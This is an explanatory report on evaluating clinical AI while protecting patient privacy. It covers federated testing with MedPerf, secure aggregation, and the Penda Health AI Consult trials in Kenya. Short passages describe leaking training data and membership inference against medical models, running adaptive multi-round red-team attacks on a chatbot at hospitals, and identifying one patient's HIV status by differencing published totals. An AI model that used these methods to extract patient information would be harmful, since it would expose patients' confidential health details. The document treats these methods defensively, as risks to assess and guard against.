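Almost any model trained on patients' notes could leak something under some prompt. To sort the serious risks from the remote ones, Tonekaboni and colleagues rate each leak by what a person must already know about the patient to trigger it and by how far the revealed information identifies somebody. They then ask who could realistically both have that knowledge and use the model.

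In one of their hypothetical cases, a user types a general request into a public program that generates brain scans and receives a near copy of a real patient's scan. The user doesn't need to know anything about the patient to trigger this leak, but the scan has no name attached. In another case, someone who already has an image of a patient's tissue tests a cancer model with it and infers that the patient belonged to the breast cancer group the model was trained on. This reveals a diagnosis, but few people have such an image.

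A leak from the Stanford model is technically possible whether a hospital keeps the model behind the doctors' login or puts it on the internet, but it is much more plausible on the internet. Behind the login, a husband with his wife's appointment reminder could not question the model, and most doctors who could question it would be able to open her chart anyway. The main worry might be a billing clerk who could use the model but not read psychiatric notes. If the model were on the internet, the husband could download it and question it himself.

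The framework helps a hospital decide whom to keep away from a model and which attacks to test first. It doesn't define an acceptable level of leakage, and Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that developers still lack clear criteria for when a leak requires action. They also point out that an ordinary data breach is often an easier way to get the same information.

### MIMIC and the commercial models

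Few researchers can work inside Stanford's closed environment. MIMIC, the collection of records from a Boston hospital, is more accessible but not public. The records are de-identified, but the notes and test results are still detailed enough that PhysioNet, the website that distributes them, controls who gets them. Researchers must take a course on research with human subjects, obtain credentials from PhysioNet, and sign a data use agreement. Under PhysioNet's licence, their obligations continue after the agreement ends.

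The agreement forbids researchers to share the data with third parties, and sending a note through an API to test a commercial language model counts as sharing. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (April 2023) suggested four services that researchers could use instead of OpenAI's own: Microsoft's Azure version of the OpenAI models, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini through its cloud platform, and Anthropic's Claude. Azure users had to opt out of human review.

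By September 2025 the advice was stricter. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) endorses no service and strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers who do use a cloud service must verify that it doesn't keep the data, train on it or let employees read it. The notice warns that even a service advertising zero retention may not meet these requirements because of internal logging or caching. If researchers can't fully verify what happens to the data, they should not use the service.

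HIPAA requires none of this for de-identified data, so the contract can be harder to satisfy than the law. Stanford's team could send fully identifiable notes to a version of GPT-5 approved for such data. A researcher at a small university who has de-identified notes but no such arrangement may be unable to find a commercial service whose practices they can check.

Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, turned MIMIC records into a test called PhysAssistBench. It has 324 sessions in English and Chinese, each with four requests from a doctor. The first asks for a single fact from the chart. Later requests use shorthand, such as "given all this", and may ask for advice or a change to the medication list. The model has to search the chart and sometimes question a simulated patient whose answers the researchers fixed in advance.

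GLM-5, an open-weight model, had the highest average score in English, at 69.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but reached the 60% mark on all four requests in only 23.5% of sessions. It reached that mark on 67.7% of individual requests. If its failures were independent, it would have passed all four in about 21% of sessions (0.677^4), so the failures were spread fairly evenly instead of clustering in a few hard sessions. All 14 models did worse when they had to question the patient, by 26 points on average. Newer models have since replaced several of these.

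Anyone with an active MIMIC agreement can obtain the sessions and see where a model went wrong, which makes the test far more useful for fixing models than a score alone. Everyone else gets the code, the scores and the models' answers. Du and colleagues describe the answers as free of patient-level data, which is doubtful, since a correct answer about a patient's potassium level contains that level. De-identification still protects the patient, but details from a restricted file can easily end up in a public one this way.

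PhysAssistBench also relies on a single hospital. Its records date from roughly 2008 to 2019 and include many intensive-care patients, so a model could pass every session and still misread the Ohio man's chart.

### How MedPerf works

Researchers can test how a model performs in different hospitals by sending it to each one, a method called *federated evaluation*. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an open platform for doing this. MLCommons, a non-profit group best known for testing the speed of AI hardware, designed the platform with hospitals, universities and companies.

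If several hospitals wanted to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice about painkillers, the work would go roughly like this:

| Step | Who does it | What leaves the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the task: which conversations count, what is dangerous, how to score | A committee of clinicians, hospitals and others | Nothing |
| Package the model with everything it needs to run | The developer | Nothing |
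| Put the records into a common format, label them and check them | Each hospital, with a program from the committee | Summary statistics, if the hospital agrees |
| Download the model and run it on the records | Each hospital, on its own computers | Nothing |
| Inspect the results file and approve it | Each hospital | The scores |

The packages are *containers*, files that hold a program and the software it depends on so that it runs the same way on different computers. The committee also supplies a container for scoring. Before a model is added to the test, the platform runs it on sample data to catch faults. The hospital can run the test offline, which makes it easier to be sure that only the results file leaves.

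Hospitals normally take several months to negotiate a data-sharing agreement. MedPerf's designers hope to shorten this with standard terms, since the records stay at the hospital. The hospital still needs a legal basis for using them, just as the Royal Free needed one for testing Streams.

Sending the model out can also expose the patients in its training data, because each hospital receives a copy. Karargyris and colleagues leave the privacy of that data to the model's owner. If the Stanford model joined such a test, it would carry parts of the notes it was trained on to every participating hospital.

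Many companies won't hand over their models. In those cases, the container can hold a small program that sends each question to the company's API. The patient's words then leave the hospital, so the developer and the hospital again have to agree on contracts, retention settings and who may read the text.

### Forty-one models at 32 hospitals

MedPerf's largest trial concerned brain scans. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, tested 41 models that outline brain tumours at 32 institutions, 24 of which had supplied no training scans. They scored each outline against one drawn by experts:

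overlap score = 2 × (volume in both outlines) / (volume of the first + volume of the second)

A score of 1 means the outlines match exactly, and two experts outlining the same tumour typically agree to about 0.83. The top-ranked model's median score was above 0.9 at most of the institutions, so it did very well on typical patients. But at a few institutions the models did noticeably worse, and even the best one failed badly on individual scans. Scores varied more between hospitals than between the leading models, which a test at one or two well-chosen hospitals could have missed.

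Setting up the software was harder than running the models. Setup took several weeks because each hospital had different equipment and the organisers had to diagnose faults through emails, video calls and log files. One graphics processor could then run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours. Five institutions ran only some of the models.

The experts' outlines also contained mistakes. After the competition, 16 institutions could share scans from 1,201 patients, and one organiser found major errors in the outlines for 125 of them, or 10.4%. Hospitals that can't share their scans have to find such errors themselves, and comparing the outlines with a good model's output would help. The fifth of patients whose outlines overlapped least with the model's included 54% of the errors, so checking about 240 scans would have found 68 bad outlines, compared with 25 in a random sample of that size.

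Zenk and colleagues could examine the models' own failures only in the scans they could access. In those scans, they saw, for example, that the best model had missed a small tumour region separate from the main one. When hospitals kept their scans private, they often could not explain a low score.

### Language models across several sites

The closest studies of language models concern federated training, in which each site trains a copy of a model and sends back the changes. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) trained and tested models that extract facts such as drug names from clinical notes. Its "sites" were separate collections of notes, including MIMIC, whose notes were much longer than the others and mentioned nearly twice as many drugs as those in one other collection. *Pub2FedIE* (2026) also used three collections in place of hospitals, and advises institutions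 to test any shared model on their own data before relying on it.

These studies show that a language model's accuracy can be measured site by site, but they did not face the practical difficulties that held up the brain-tumour study, such as incompatible computers and busy staff. They also carry a greater privacy risk than evaluation alone because, according to *Pub2FedIE*, the changes each site sends back can reveal something about the notes behind them. A score contains far less information.

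A chatbot's answers are also harder to score than a list of drug names. Someone at each hospital has to decide which answers were dangerous, or the hospitals have to run the same grading model locally and check its grades against those of their own pharmacists. If one hospital's pharmacist is stricter than another's, the chatbot will look worse there.

### Combining the results of three hospitals

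In this invented example, three hospitals test the same chatbot on samples of their patients' conversations.

| Hospital | Conversations checked | Dangerous answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 8,000 | 16 | 0.2% |
| Second | 1,500 | 6 | 0.4% |
| Third | 500 | 8 | 1.6% |
| All three | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% |

The pooled rate in the last row is total failures divided by total conversations. Calculating it requires both counts from each hospital, because percentages alone don't show how much weight each result deserves. The plain average of the three rates is much higher, at 0.73%.

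Which figure is right depends on how many conversations each hospital handles. Ohio dominates the pooled rate only because its staff checked the most conversations. If each hospital handles 20,000 conversations a month, they should expect about 40, 80 and 320 dangerous answers. That is 440 in 60,000, or 0.73%, which is more than twice the pooled rate.

Neither figure would show that the third hospital's rate is eight times Ohio's. With only 500 conversations, the third hospital's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 3.1%, but even the low end is above the likely range for Ohio. *Flow of Knowledge* (2025) therefore reports the worst site's accuracy as well as the average. It also uses the harmonic mean, a kind of average that gives weak sites more weight. The harmonic mean helps little when failures are rare. Here the three accuracies are 99.8%, 99.6% and 98.4%, and their harmonic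 mean is within a hundredth of a percentage point of the plain average.

### How two totals can expose one patient

Even a total can reveal something about an individual if somebody compares it with another total. Suppose a hospital tests a program that predicts which patients have HIV, and reports that 23 of the 412 patients in the test were HIV-positive. One man then withdraws his records. The hospital repeats the test and reports 22 out of 411. Anyone who knows that he withdrew now knows that he has HIV, because

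his result = first total − second total = 23 − 22 = 1

If he had been negative, the second total would still have been 23. Publishing percentages to one decimal place wouldn't hide his result, because the rate falls from 5.6% to 5.4% but would have stayed at 5.6% if he had been negative.

Many hospitals refuse to publish counts below a *minimum cell size*, such as 11. This stops a report from stating that one man in his eighties in a particular town has HIV. It doesn't stop readers from subtracting 22 from 23, because both numbers are above the limit. Readers can also work out a hidden number from the rest of a table. If there were 30 failures in all, and two of the three age groups had 16 and 11, the third had 3. The hospital would have to hide a second number as well.

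To prevent the subtraction, a hospital can wait until many patients have joined or left before it publishes a new total. It can also add a little random noise to each total, as in differential privacy.

Minimum cell sizes are a problem for safety testing because dangerous failures are rare. With a minimum of 11, the second and third hospitals in the example could not report their 6 and 8 dangerous answers. Only Ohio, which had the lowest rate, could publish its count.

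### Adding up numbers that nobody sees

*Secure aggregation* lets hospitals calculate a joint total without showing anyone their own counts. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number. One adds it to its count and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel when somebody adds up the results. The hospitals do this arithmetic as if on a dial that returns to 0 after 999, so that the size of a result reveals nothing about the count behind it.

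In this example, Ohio shares the number 412 with the second hospital and 730 with the third, and the second and third share 95.

| Hospital | True count | Calculation | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 16 | 16 + 412 + 730 = 1,158 | 158 |
| Second | 6 | 6 − 412 + 95 = −311 | 689 |
| Third | 8 | 8 − 730 − 95 = −817 | 183 |

The three numbers add up to 1,030, which the dial shows as 30, the correct total. The organiser can't work out any hospital's count from the number that hospital sent.

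The method has several weaknesses. If the third hospital's computer fails before it sends its number, the random numbers no longer cancel and the total is meaningless. Practical systems include a way to recover from this, and they would need one, since five institutions in the brain-tumour study didn't finish every run. Two of the three hospitals could also combine their counts and subtract them from the total to find the third's. The organiser also can't tell if a hospital has sent a wrong number by mistake.

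Secure aggregation would also have hidden the brain-tumour study's main finding, that some hospitals got much worse results than others. In MedPerf, each hospital approves its own scores and the organisers can compare them. For the chatbot, a secure total of 30 dangerous answers would let the small hospitals take part, but nobody would learn that the third hospital had a serious problem. Its staff would know their own rate, but not that it was eight times Ohio's. Hospitals would learn more if they trusted one another enough to share separate counts with a small committee.

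### A score without the failing case

A developer who receives a score of 1.6% from the third hospital can see that there may be a problem there, but not what is causing it. The chatbot could be misreading the medication lists, or the patients could be writing in Spanish. In a closed environment like Stanford's, or one of the EU's secure processing environments, the developer could at least read the failed answers. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that MedPerf gives outsiders no way to explore a hospital's data, and that the hospital's staff have to run each test.

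Sending the model to the records hinders red-teaming more than ordinary testing because each attack depends on the reply to the last one. If a hospital took a week to run each round and approve the results, a five-round attack like those in DAS would take five weeks, and the tester would still see only how many attacks had worked.

The tester could instead package the attacking program and send it to the hospital along with the chatbot. The program could then read the chatbot's replies and adapt within minutes, and only the success rate would leave the hospital. But the most useful result of red-teaming is the wording that worked, and a successful prompt built on a real chart may contain the patient's details. Someone at the hospital would have to read the prompt and rewrite it around an invented patient before the developer could see it.

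Developers can also use scores to test a specific suspicion. They could ask each hospital to run every chart twice, once as written and once with any pause in a medicine stated in a plain sentence. If Ohio's dangerous answers fell from 16 to 4 and the other hospitals' counts barely changed, the likely cause would be the way Ohio's nurses record dates. (With a minimum cell size of 11, Ohio could report only that the count had fallen below 11, which would still be informative.) The developer could find this cause without seeing a chart, but only if they already suspected the dates.

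## Penda Health in Kenya: clinicians checking the model during care

A clinician treating a patient already has the record open and can ask the patient about anything it leaves out. If that clinician checks a model's advice before acting on it, no one else has to read the record to catch mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, has tried this on tens of thousands of visits with a tool called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most Penda patients see a *clinical officer*, who has three years of training and a year's internship, and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor.

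### How AI Consult works

The tool is part of Penda's electronic record and runs whenever the clinical officer finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on. It sends GPT-4o the notes so far, with a prompt that covers Kenyan guidelines, local diseases and Penda's own procedures. After about three seconds, it returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

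| Colour | Meaning | What the clinical officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which she can open or ignore |
| Red | Possible danger | A pop-up, which she must acknowledge before continuing |

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but a yellow warning from the AI tool suggested checking his heart because it was beating fast. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

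The clinical officer makes the decision and can leave even a red warning unresolved. If she changes the notes, the tool checks them again.

Penda worked out the tool's details by watching staff use it. An early design checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Another version flagged children's notes for lacking a blood pressure reading, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Penda could correct such faults by changing its own prompts and software, without OpenAI retraining the model.

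### The 2025 study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025, although the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579. Penda randomly chose half the clinical officers at each clinic to use AI Consult. For the others, AI Consult ran in *shadow mode*, in which the model checked the notes and the software stored its warnings without showing them.

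OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to grade the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians didn't know that the study involved an AI tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after staff had spent a month getting used to the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error.

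| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with it | Relative reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

Even with the tool, the physicians found fault with the treatment in about half the visits. They also often disagreed about whether an error was present, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have produced these results.

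A more serious concern is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinical officers with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 in the other group. Some errors may have disappeared only because officers wrote down more of what they would have done anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by having a physician at the clinic judge the plans without knowing which had AI help. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used that design at two Nigerian clinics.

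Coaching seems to have mattered a lot. At first, officers with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as officers who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, and told each officer how her record on red warnings compared with others'. The unresolved rate fell to 20%, while it stayed near 40% among officers who couldn't see the warnings. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. But by then Penda had also fixed slow and unreliable warnings, and staff had had more practice, so the study can't isolate the effect of coaching.

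Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients didn't respond. The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

Staff filed 12 safety reports, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer in the shadow group. The model had produced several red warnings, but the officer could not see them. In the AI group, a baby with low oxygen died. The model had recommended oxygen, but pop-ups were unreliable at that stage and nobody knows whether the officer saw the warning. Penda judged that both deaths might have been preventable. Shadow mode lets a clinic test a model without exposing patients to its bad advice, but it also withholds advice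 that could help them.

### The randomised trial

A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes followed between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe enrolling 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers. They counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

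Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, but the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures without mentioning that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

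Six Kenyan family physicians judged the notes better with AI Consult. The odds of a good rating were about 1.7 times as high for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in outcomes.

Most people with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinic does, which is probably much of the reason outcomes didn't change when the notes improved. It also means that someone has to read the notes to find most of a clinic's errors, because waiting for patients to get worse would miss them.

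OpenAI paid for the first study and helped analyse it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

### What left the clinic

The tool sent visit notes to OpenAI without patient identifiers, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). In the trial, this meant removing names, contact details and national identity numbers. Symptoms and test results had to stay in, because the model can't check a diagnosis without them.

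Penda also trained its staff not to type identifiers into their notes. When its data team checked the notes for the 2025 study, it found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000 and removed them. That check took place after the visits, but the live tool sends notes within seconds. At the same rate, with 400,000 visits a year, Penda would send OpenAI about 200 notes with possible identifiers annually.

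| Who saw patient data in the 2025 study | What they saw | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The treating clinical officer | The patient and the record | Care |
| OpenAI's model | Notes without identifiers | To produce the warnings |
| Penda's clinical leaders | Notes, warnings and final records, from over 8,000 model calls a day | Coaching and safety |
| The research team, including OpenAI staff | Records without identifiers, from patients who had consented | Analysis |
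| The 108 physicians | Notes without identifiers from 5,666 visits | Grading |

How long OpenAI itself kept the notes would have depended on Penda's retention settings, as it does for American customers.

Penda's general consent form covered follow-up calls and research on data without identifiers. Patients had agreed to it for 78% of eligible visits, and the study excluded the rest. Patients could withdraw until 15 days after the study ended, but nobody did. The ethics committee of Amref Health Africa, a Nairobi-based health charity, did not require separate consent for the study because the data was routine and had no identifiers. The health ministry, the Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County also approved the study, and the national science commission issued a research licence.

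AI Consult was designed to check every visit, so refusing the research form probably kept a patient's notes out of the study but did not stop them from being sent to the model. In shadow mode, the notes went to OpenAI even though the patient's clinician would never see the result, which is hard to describe as direct care.

In the trial, which was more open about this, research assistants told patients that an AI tool would help the clinician and asked for their written consent. Of the 10,913 eligible patients, 97% agreed. The trial had already excluded people who didn't want follow-up calls, so true willingness was somewhat lower. Still, the result shows that researchers can ask for consent in person before a visit without ending up with a small, unusual sample.

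Both studies report compliance with Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, which resembles the GDPR. The Act requires a lawful basis for using personal data and treats health data as sensitive. A health care provider or someone with a duty of confidentiality must generally be responsible for health data. Sending sensitive data abroad requires the person's consent and suitable safeguards, and the Act also limits commercial use.

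Much therefore depends on whether notes without names still count as personal data. The act treats data as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person any longer. During the withdrawal period, the data was only pseudonymised, because Penda could still find and delete a particular patient's data. OpenAI may have had no means of identifying anyone, much like Deloitte in the European case about the Spanish bank, but that judgment doesn't bind Kenyan courts.

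### Sending corrections to the developer

This arrangement avoids much of the privacy problem during care. The clinical officer needs no new permission to compare a warning with the patient she is treating, and Penda's leaders can study failures as part of running the clinics. The model provider still receives the notes, but its staff don't have to read them.

The privacy problem returns when a correction goes to the developer. In the 2025 study, clinical officers rated 19,493 of the tool's 155,450 responses, giving 1,069 a thumbs down and the rest a thumbs up. A thumbs down alone discloses nothing about the patient, but an engineer can't learn from it what went wrong. As with doctors' edits to AI-drafted notes, the developer needs the text behind the correction, which an American hospital could send only within the limits of HIPAA and its contract.

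Penda can help correct some of the model's errors by passing on a fact, without sharing any patient's record. For example, an earlier version of AI Consult read "FGC", which Penda's staff use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. But if the model misses a disease because of how several findings combine, an engineer will probably need the patient's whole note to correct the error.

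OpenAI's researchers were able to study real failures in 2025 because the patients' research consent and the ethics approval allowed it. That permission covered only one study, whose data the researchers must destroy five years after publication. It didn't give the people who train the model a regular way to learn about failures.

Within a year of publication, the trial's researchers intend to release de-identified notes, the model's responses, the experts' scores and the patients' outcomes for 2,000 visits. Any developer could then test a model on real cases with known results, which is rare in this field. The researchers will have to check that unusual combinations of age, illness and treatment don't identify anyone, because they can't recall a public file. Until the release, other researchers can apply for access, which may take two months.

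### When the clinician accepts a mistake

All of this relies on clinicians noticing bad advice. Some evidence on how well they do comes from AI Consult's first version, which they had to start by pressing a button. Penda's own audit of 99 responses found none harmful. In contrast, Kenyan doctors who reviewed 1,469 visits for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found potentially harmful advice in 115, or 7.8%. At that rate, an audit of 99 responses would find no harmful advice only about once in 3,000 tries, so the two groups of reviewers probably used different standards.

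Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared at least partly in the final notes, whereas clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice, by the researchers' count. The cases rated as major safety concerns suggest an explanation for this difference. When the researchers reviewed them again, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, while good advice usually requires a change. The researchers found no patient who had come to harm as a result, but oversight still fails when the clinician and the model make the same mistake.

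In the later trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed 20% of the warnings fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Since nearly all the advice was sound, their usual mistake must have been to ignore good advice or follow only part of it.

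Green ticks pose a different risk, because they give the officer no reason to look again. In the 2025 study, the physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's final rating for treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. For the choice of tests, the colours had no clear relationship with errors.

Unlike these studies, a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025 deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice to measure *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the design. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got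 some with serious mistakes inserted. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the mistakes were in three of the six cases, and that the physicians who received them averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. It calls this a 14-point reduction "from AI exposure". The raw gap is 11.6 points, so the 14 is presumably an adjusted figure. More importantly, both groups had access to AI, so the trial shows how much harm wrong advice does compared with right advice, but not whether doctors would do better without AI.

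If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the physicians scored about 23 points lower on those. That is a large effect for people who had been trained to expect mistakes and were free to ignore the advice. But half the cases contained an error, far more than at Penda. If 7.8% of cases had bad advice and each error lowered the score by 23 points, the average loss would be 1.8 points, and good advice in the other cases could easily make up for it. However, doctors who rarely see an error may check less carefully. The physicians in the study also had no patient to examine, and an examination is one of the best ways to discover that the model is wrong.

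### Approval before the patient sees an answer

AI Consult wouldn't have helped the man in Ohio with the swollen knee, because no clinician was present when he wrote at 11.40 pm. Google has worked on a design for that situation using *AMIE*, its experimental system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) presents a version that interviews the patient but may not give individual advice. A primary care physician, who doesn't have to be present during the conversation, later reviews the case on a special screen and authorises the decision.

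| | AI Consult | AMIE with physician oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who questions the patient | The clinical officer | The AI |
| Who decides | The same officer | A physician who wasn't in the conversation |
| New human reader | None | The physician, as part of treatment |
| If the reviewer misses an error | The officer may still notice something in the patient | The advice goes to the patient |

Google tested AMIE with simulated patients, and Agweyu and colleagues note that AMIE found the most appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in most cases. This result doesn't show how often a busy physician would stop a wrong answer from reaching a real patient.

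With this design, the Ohio chatbot could ask the man whether he had hit his head, then hold its answer about ibuprofen until a pharmacist approved it. At two minutes each, checking 20,000 conversations a month would take about 670 hours, the work of roughly four full-time pharmacists, and some of them would have to work nights. The man might also take the ibuprofen while he waited. The hospital could limit the checks to questions about medicines, but it would depend on software to recognise those questions.

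The pharmacist would also be reading a fluent draft, much like the physicians in Pakistan. The hospital could test how well the pharmacists' review protects patients by adding invented conversations with known errors to the queue, which exposes no patient's data. If the chatbot drafted two dangerous answers a month and the pharmacists stopped 45 of 50 planted ones, about one dangerous answer would get through every five months, assuming the real errors are no harder to spot than the planted ones.
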